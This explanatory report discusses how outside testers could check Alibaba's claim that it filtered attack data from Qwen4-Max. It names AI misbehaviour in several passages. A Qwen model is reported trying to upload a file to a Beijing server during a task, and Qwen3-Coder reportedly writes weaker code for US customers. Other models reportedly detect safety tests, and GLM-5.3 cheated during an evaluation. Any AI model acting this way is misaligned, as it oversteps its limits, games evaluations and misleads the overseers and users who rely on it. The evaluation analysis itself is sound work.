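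### Evaluators that test rival models

No government assessment of Qwen4-Max is known. A useful one would resemble the American assessment of GLM-5.2, in which CAISI covered cyber capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters, so that readers could distinguish what the model was able to do from what it would refuse to do. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. It planned to test Kimi K3 once Moonshot published the weights. Qwen4-Max has closed weights, so it wouldn't qualify for a similar series of open-weight models.

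Private evaluators offer little more information. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has safety reports on 78 models. The five newest reports cover models released from 10 to 18 November, but not Qwen4-Max, which was released on 16 November.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including offensive cyber requests, while still answering harmless ones. The index currently covers only requests with almost no legitimate use, so it excludes the dual-use questions that matter most here. A good score would also show that a model refuses harmful requests, not that it lacks the knowledge to answer them.

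### What has Alibaba disclosed before?

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes an index that gives developers a point for each kind of information they make public. Its *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, covers the older Qwen3 and gives Alibaba 3 out of 16 points for training data. Alibaba earned two points for explaining the source and purpose of its synthetic text, and one for disclosing the size of the dataset, 36 trillion tokens.

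Alibaba got no points on the index's three questions about data processing, which cover what a developer did to its data, why, and by what technique. The answers can be short, as the index's example of a good one lists six steps in one sentence. Three such answers about Qwen4-Max would fill most of the gaps in the press reports.

Alibaba probably has much of this information. The Stanford report quotes Alibaba's paper on Qwen3, which describes a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. Alibaba used the labels to filter and mix its data, and compared mixtures by training small models on them. If it used a similar system for Qwen4-Max, it could have counted the attack documents it removed. It could also have compared small models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, which is the test outsiders most need.

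Other Chinese developers also publish little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, according to a Reuters story summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no results of their own.

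SemiAnalysis counted publications, and the companies may have run many more tests in private. The total also combines nine companies and ends two months before Qwen4-Max came out, so it can't show whether Alibaba is better or worse than the rest. But it means Alibaba's brief account of its internal tests is normal for the industry in China.

### Two findings about earlier Qwen models

Outsiders have found worrying behaviour in earlier Qwen models. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an incident involving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. According to ChinaTechNews's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, looked for file-transfer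 tools and tried to upload a short test text to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. Cohere's sealed test environment blocked the upload.

This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether Alibaba had built in the behaviour or the model had learned it by accident, for instance from records of agents working in Alibaba's own training environments.

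*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects objections from critics who doubt that the evidence supports anything sinister. Cohere published a record of only one incident, and the record ends before the outcome of the upload. Its script for reproducing the behaviour gives the model a text to continue that stops just before a web address, which may steer the model towards writing one. Nobody ran other developers' models in the same environment for comparison. Many of the critics think an accident of training is the most likely explanation. Cohere also sells its own models to governments and benefits if they distrust Chinese ones.

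Whichever explanation is right, the incident doesn't show whether data filtering works, because uploading a file takes one ordinary command that a model would learn from any guide to system administration. If the behaviour was an accident of training, though, unwanted material got into Alibaba's post-training data unnoticed. A filter for attack exercises could miss some of them in the same way.

The second finding, from Hirundo, a company that sells modified models, is that the security of Qwen3-Coder's programs varies with the named customer. According to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), Hirundo had the model build the same web service repeatedly and attacked each working copy with ready-made exploits. Copies for "a US defense contractor" were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than copies for a Chinese one. Telling the model to write secure code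 didn't solve the problem.

The 19 per cent is a relative increase, so the strength of this result depends on how many copies were hackable to begin with. Hirundo had the model build 190 copies for each contractor. If, for illustration, half of the Chinese contractor's copies were hackable, the American contractor's share would be 59.5 per cent. The standard error of that 9.5-point gap is about 5 points, so chance could explain much of it. Luria also cites the consulting firm Booz Allen, which found a larger effect in the same model when the customer was the US government. Hirundo's result doesn't test filtering, because naming a different customer in the prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training.

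### Why access through an interface is not enough

If Qwen4-Max fails to exploit the photo app's flaw, a tester who uses the model only through Alibaba's services can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a hidden refusal or filter blocked the answer. Alibaba's servers may also have altered the instructions or passed the request to a weaker model.

A tester can narrow down why the model failed by putting a guide to the missing technique in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, it probably lacked the knowledge before, since a guide to attacks wouldn't normally make a model more willing to attack. If it fails again, the tester learns little, because the model may lack the skill to use the guide or a classifier may have reacted to the guide.

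BB Arena's result is slightly more informative because Qwen4-Max never openly refused. Its 91 failures probably reflect limited skill, at least in part. However, some models behave differently when they detect a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Qwen4-Max can also detect tests, testers can't assume that it always performs as well as it can.

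Two testers who send the same request a month apart may also get different answers from the same weights if Alibaba has changed its filters in between.

### A fair test

A fair test would set three tasks for every flaw, each in a new session. For the photo app, the model would first get the source code and have to find the missing size check. In the second session, it would get a description of the flaw and have to write a patch. In the third, it would get the same description and the picture that crashes the app, and have to take over the phone. Because all three tasks concern the same flaw, a gap between the scores can't come from one type of task using easier software.

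Existing benchmarks do parts of this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* sets detection, exploit and patch tasks based on 40 bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws. Vals AI's CyberBench accepts a patch only if it blocks the flaw and the program's normal functions still work. The Cyber Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September covers finding, reproducing and patching flaws. It shows successes separately from tasks that safety systems blocked, but none of its tasks require an exploit.

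Testers should also count refusals in exploit tasks separately. Suppose Qwen4-Max gets 100 exploit tasks, refuses 40, completes 12 and fails 48. It completed 12 per cent of the tasks, or 20 per cent of those it attempted. It might have been able to complete none of the refused tasks or all of them, so the share it could have completed lies anywhere between 12 and 52 per cent. With that many refusals, testers would learn very little about filtering.

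Qwen4-Max is better in general than Qwen3.8-Max, the obvious model to compare it with. 一水 (2026), in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*, reports that it scored 9 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, with the same total number of parameters. We would therefore expect its exploit score to rise if Alibaba had removed no attack data, or had removed some without effect.

The earlier example of a three-step patch and a ten-step exploit gives a rough idea of how much. If a model is equally reliable at every step, the two success rates are related by:

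exploit success = (patch success)^(10/3)

The patch scores below are invented, as is the exploit score in the last row. The other exploit scores follow from the formula.

| | Patches | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50% | 10% |
| Qwen4-Max, if the removal had no effect | 60% | 18% |
| Qwen4-Max, if the removal weakened only attack skill | 60% | 5% |

In this example, an exploit score that stayed at 10 per cent would mean that something had held back the model's attack skill. Real tasks don't follow the formula this neatly, so testers would need to measure how patch and exploit scores rise together in other developers' models, preferably ones trained on unfiltered data.

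The test also needs enough flaws. With 40, the standard error of the gap between 10 and 18 per cent is about 7.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap. With 400, it is about 2.4 points. All the flaws should be newer than both models' training data.

The test should give credit for partial progress, as BB Arena does with its four stages, because Qwen3.8-Max apparently completed only 3 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks. Testers must also check how a model reached its answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular caught the model breaking its instructions during an evaluation. An exploit score that includes such shortcuts would overstate what the model can do to a real target.

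Qwen3.8-Max is a practical comparison because the text version of its weights is public. Testers could run the exploit tasks both on their own copy and through Alibaba's service. If the downloaded copy did much better, Alibaba's online filters would be the likely reason, and the filters might also be lowering Qwen4-Max's score.

### What would open Qwen4 models add?

Testers who download a model can rule out hidden filters and remove most refusals. *How Good Is Qwen 3.8 For Cybersecurity?* (Veiseh, 2026) describes a test by the security company MindFort, which used a copy of Qwen3.8-27B that someone had already stripped of refusals. Running on a single graphics processor, the model found 45 confirmed vulnerabilities, most of them minor. Refusals are unlikely to explain its weak results on serious flaws, so it probably lacked the skill.

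Testers could use the same approach on the new generation with Qwen4-35B-A3B. They could also measure how well it predicts text, using the penalty from pretraining. They would collect recent patches and exploit write-ups, then compare its average penalty on each type of text with that of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an older model of the same size. If the new model predicted patches better and exploit write-ups worse, Alibaba probably filtered its pretraining data. Post-training also affects these averages, so the test would work best on a base version, saved before post-training began.

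Another check is to fine-tune the model on attack material and measure how quickly its exploit scores rise. Slow relearning, like that of the filtered biology models, would point to a gap in the model's knowledge. Fast relearning would suggest that the model already had the knowledge or could learn it easily because of its general coding skill.

These tests can't confirm what Alibaba did to Qwen4-Max, because it may have filtered one model and not the other. But clear signs of filtering in the small model would make Alibaba's claim about Qwen4-Max easier to believe.

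### Do any rules require disclosure?

Neither Chinese nor EU rules appear to require Alibaba to tell the public how it removed attack data. But China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to explain the sources, size and types of their training data to regulators during official inspections. Under a national standard from 2025, companies should also screen data before training, but mainly for illegal, discriminatory or politically forbidden content. They give their assessments to the authorities and don't have to publish them.

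The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering this kind of filtering. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation that includes how it cleaned and filtered the training data, and the EU's AI Office can request it. The public gets only a summary of the training content, based on a European Commission template. The template covers the removal of illegal content, but most writing about cyberattacks is legal, so a company could complete it without mentioning a filter like Alibaba's.

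The Act has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Qwen4-Max's total is unknown. If Alibaba used as many tokens as for Qwen3, the rule of thumb from the previous section gives:

6 × 71 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Qwen4-Max would then be over the limit. If Alibaba offered the model in the EU, it would have to test for serious risks and reduce them, but it could still disclose many of the details only to the AI Office.

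The same calculation puts Qwen4-35B-A3B, the only Qwen4 model that anyone can download and modify, at about a fifteenth of the limit. The Act exempts open-source models below the limit from the documentation requirement, though their developers must still publish the summary of training content. If Alibaba's licence qualifies as open source, the company wouldn't have to document filtering for this model.
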